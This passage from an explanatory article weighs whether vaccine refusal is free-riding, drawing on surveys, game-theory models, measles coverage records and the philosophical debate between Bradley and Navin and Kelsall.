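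When people had to pay for the vaccine, 5.7 per cent refused it, and 24 per cent of these considered it unnecessary because China had brought the outbreak under control. They were relying on other people's precautions, which resembles free-riding, but those precautions were mostly measures other than vaccination. De Donder and colleagues asked directly about relying on other people's vaccination in France and the United States, where it came well behind side effects as a reason for refusing a childhood vaccine.

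These surveys may underestimate free-riding. With an R0 of 15, a parent who believes that the measles vaccine is half as bad as measles would accept it in an unvaccinated population, where the risk of infection is 93 per cent, but decline it at 90 per cent coverage, where the risk is 33 per cent. Asked why they declined, the parent might truthfully cite side effects, but they would have accepted the same side effects if nobody else were vaccinated.

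It would be better to ask respondents whether they would accept the vaccine if hardly anyone else had taken it. Ibuka and colleagues cite an earlier survey that came close to this, in which parents said they would be less likely to vaccinate a child if most of the child's contacts were vaccinated. But in De Donder and colleagues' survey, most respondents said that established herd immunity would encourage them to vaccinate. The answers evidently depend on how researchers phrase the question, and people may not know what they would do in a situation they have never been in.

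### What vaccination records can show

Vaccination records measure behaviour instead of intentions, and some of them contradict the strict prediction. Germany did not require measles vaccination until 2020, yet its coverage averaged 97 per cent over five years, according to the official figures that De Donder and colleagues used. The herd immunity threshold is 94 per cent for a perfect vaccine and an R0 of 16. Perfectly informed, selfish parents in a closed population would have stopped vaccinating before coverage reached that threshold. German parents may have feared imported cases, trusted their doctors or seen no real drawback in the vaccine. Some of the remaining 3 per cent could still have been free-riding.

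Measles vaccination among kindergarten children in the United States fell from 95.2 per cent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, according to official figures. States require vaccination for school but allow exemptions. The United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years. Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025, after a year of continuous transmission. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that 84 per cent of children worldwide received a first dose of measles vaccine in 2024 and 76 per cent received a second.

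The American decline may have causes other than free-riding, since distrust, misinformation, clinic closures and easier exemptions also reduce coverage. With an R0 of 15, the classical model predicts the American figure of 92.5 per cent if parents think the vaccine is a ninth as bad as measles (r = 1/9). But this match is not evidence for the model, because some value of r will match any coverage below the threshold. In 2024–25, 3.6 per cent of American kindergarten children had an exemption from at least one vaccine, so at least half of those without a complete record of measles vaccination had no exemption. Some had probably missed an appointment or not handed in the paperwork.

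Ntais and Talias consider game theory less useful where poor access, mistrust or misinformation is the main cause of refusal. They warn against equating a patient who cannot reach a vaccination site with a well-off person who avoids contributing. A subsidy can help someone who finds vaccination too expensive, but someone who distrusts the vaccine may take a payment as a sign that it is unusually dangerous.

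The timing of a decline in vaccination is more informative than its size. If people are free-riding, coverage should recover once the disease returns, whereas people who believe a vaccine is more dangerous than the disease would keep refusing it. The surges in vaccination after the pertussis epidemics in England and Wales are consistent with free-riding, though self-interest is not the only possible explanation. Ibuka and colleagues cite other studies in which demand for vaccines rose with the level of disease. The theory depends on this response, but people can react to an outbreak without having thought about other people's immunity.

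Unvaccinated people often live close together, as in the Dutch religious communities where measles spread in 1999 and 2000. Free-riding should instead spread them out among vaccinated neighbours, because going without the vaccine is safest when everyone nearby has had it. Shared beliefs, imitation and poor local services explain the clusters better. The clusters do not rule out free-riding, however, because people who judge their risk by national coverage may not realise how little protection they have locally.

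### Is everyone who refuses a free-rider?

Philosophers disagree about whether to call people free-riders if they refuse a vaccine because they fear it or do not want its benefits. Bradley and Navin argued in 2021 that vaccine refusal is not free-riding, because refusers often lack the attitudes and intentions of free-riders. A passenger who evades a fare wants the bus to run and hopes that others will pay for it, whereas a parent who believes that a vaccine is poisonous may wish that nobody took it.

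Kelsall (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding*, replies that these attitudes are irrelevant. He adopts the philosopher Garrett Cullity's definition of an unfair free-rider. Someone who benefits from a collective good without contributing a reasonable share is an unfair free-rider if three conditions hold. For that person, the good must be worth the burden of contributing. A general rule that people contribute in similar cases must not leave practically everyone worse off. And there must be no legitimate moral objection to the good or to contributing to it.

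Under this definition, a person can free-ride on a benefit they never asked for. Kelsall gives the example of John, who lives at the end of a potholed private road. He refuses to help pay for repairs because he knows his neighbours will pay anyway, and then drives on the mended road. John never agreed to the scheme, but he still treats his neighbours unfairly. In Kelsall's contrasting example, elves clean a street overnight and then bill the residents, who owe nothing because a general duty to pay for unrequested services would ruin everyone.

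Kelsall puts COVID-19 vaccination in the same category as the road. He argues that vaccination also relieves hospitals, helps end restrictions and reduces new variants, so his argument does not depend on a country reaching the herd immunity threshold. He concedes that unvaccinated people who live in clusters benefit less from herd immunity and may not be free-riding on it, though they may still benefit from the end of restrictions. He also responds to Verweij, who accepts that refusing vaccination is free-riding but denies that it is unfair.

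Game theorists can also reply to Bradley and Navin that as coverage rises, the risk of going unvaccinated falls for everyone, including people who have never heard of herd immunity. The incentive to free-ride therefore exists whatever motivates the people who refuse today, and it would remain even if every frightened parent were reassured. This argument supports the prediction about well-informed, self-interested people, but it doesn't show that such people account for the refusals in any actual country.

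In the models, a parent is a free-rider if they refuse the vaccine now but would accept it in an unvaccinated population, even if they overestimate its side effects. A parent who would refuse at any coverage is not a free-rider by this definition, although their child also benefits from other children's immunity. Kelsall's moral definition can include both parents, because it depends on what people receive and whether they contribute.

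Many people seem to judge those who refuse vaccination without considering their motives. In three online experiments with 1,032 participants, Korn measured how generous people were towards others before and after learning whether they had taken the vaccine in the I-Vax game. Vaccinated participants became less generous towards unvaccinated people, whether or not they belonged to the same group. Unvaccinated participants were also less generous towards unvaccinated people than towards vaccinated people, though the difference was smaller. Korn concludes that people, including some who don't vaccinate, regard vaccination as a social contract.
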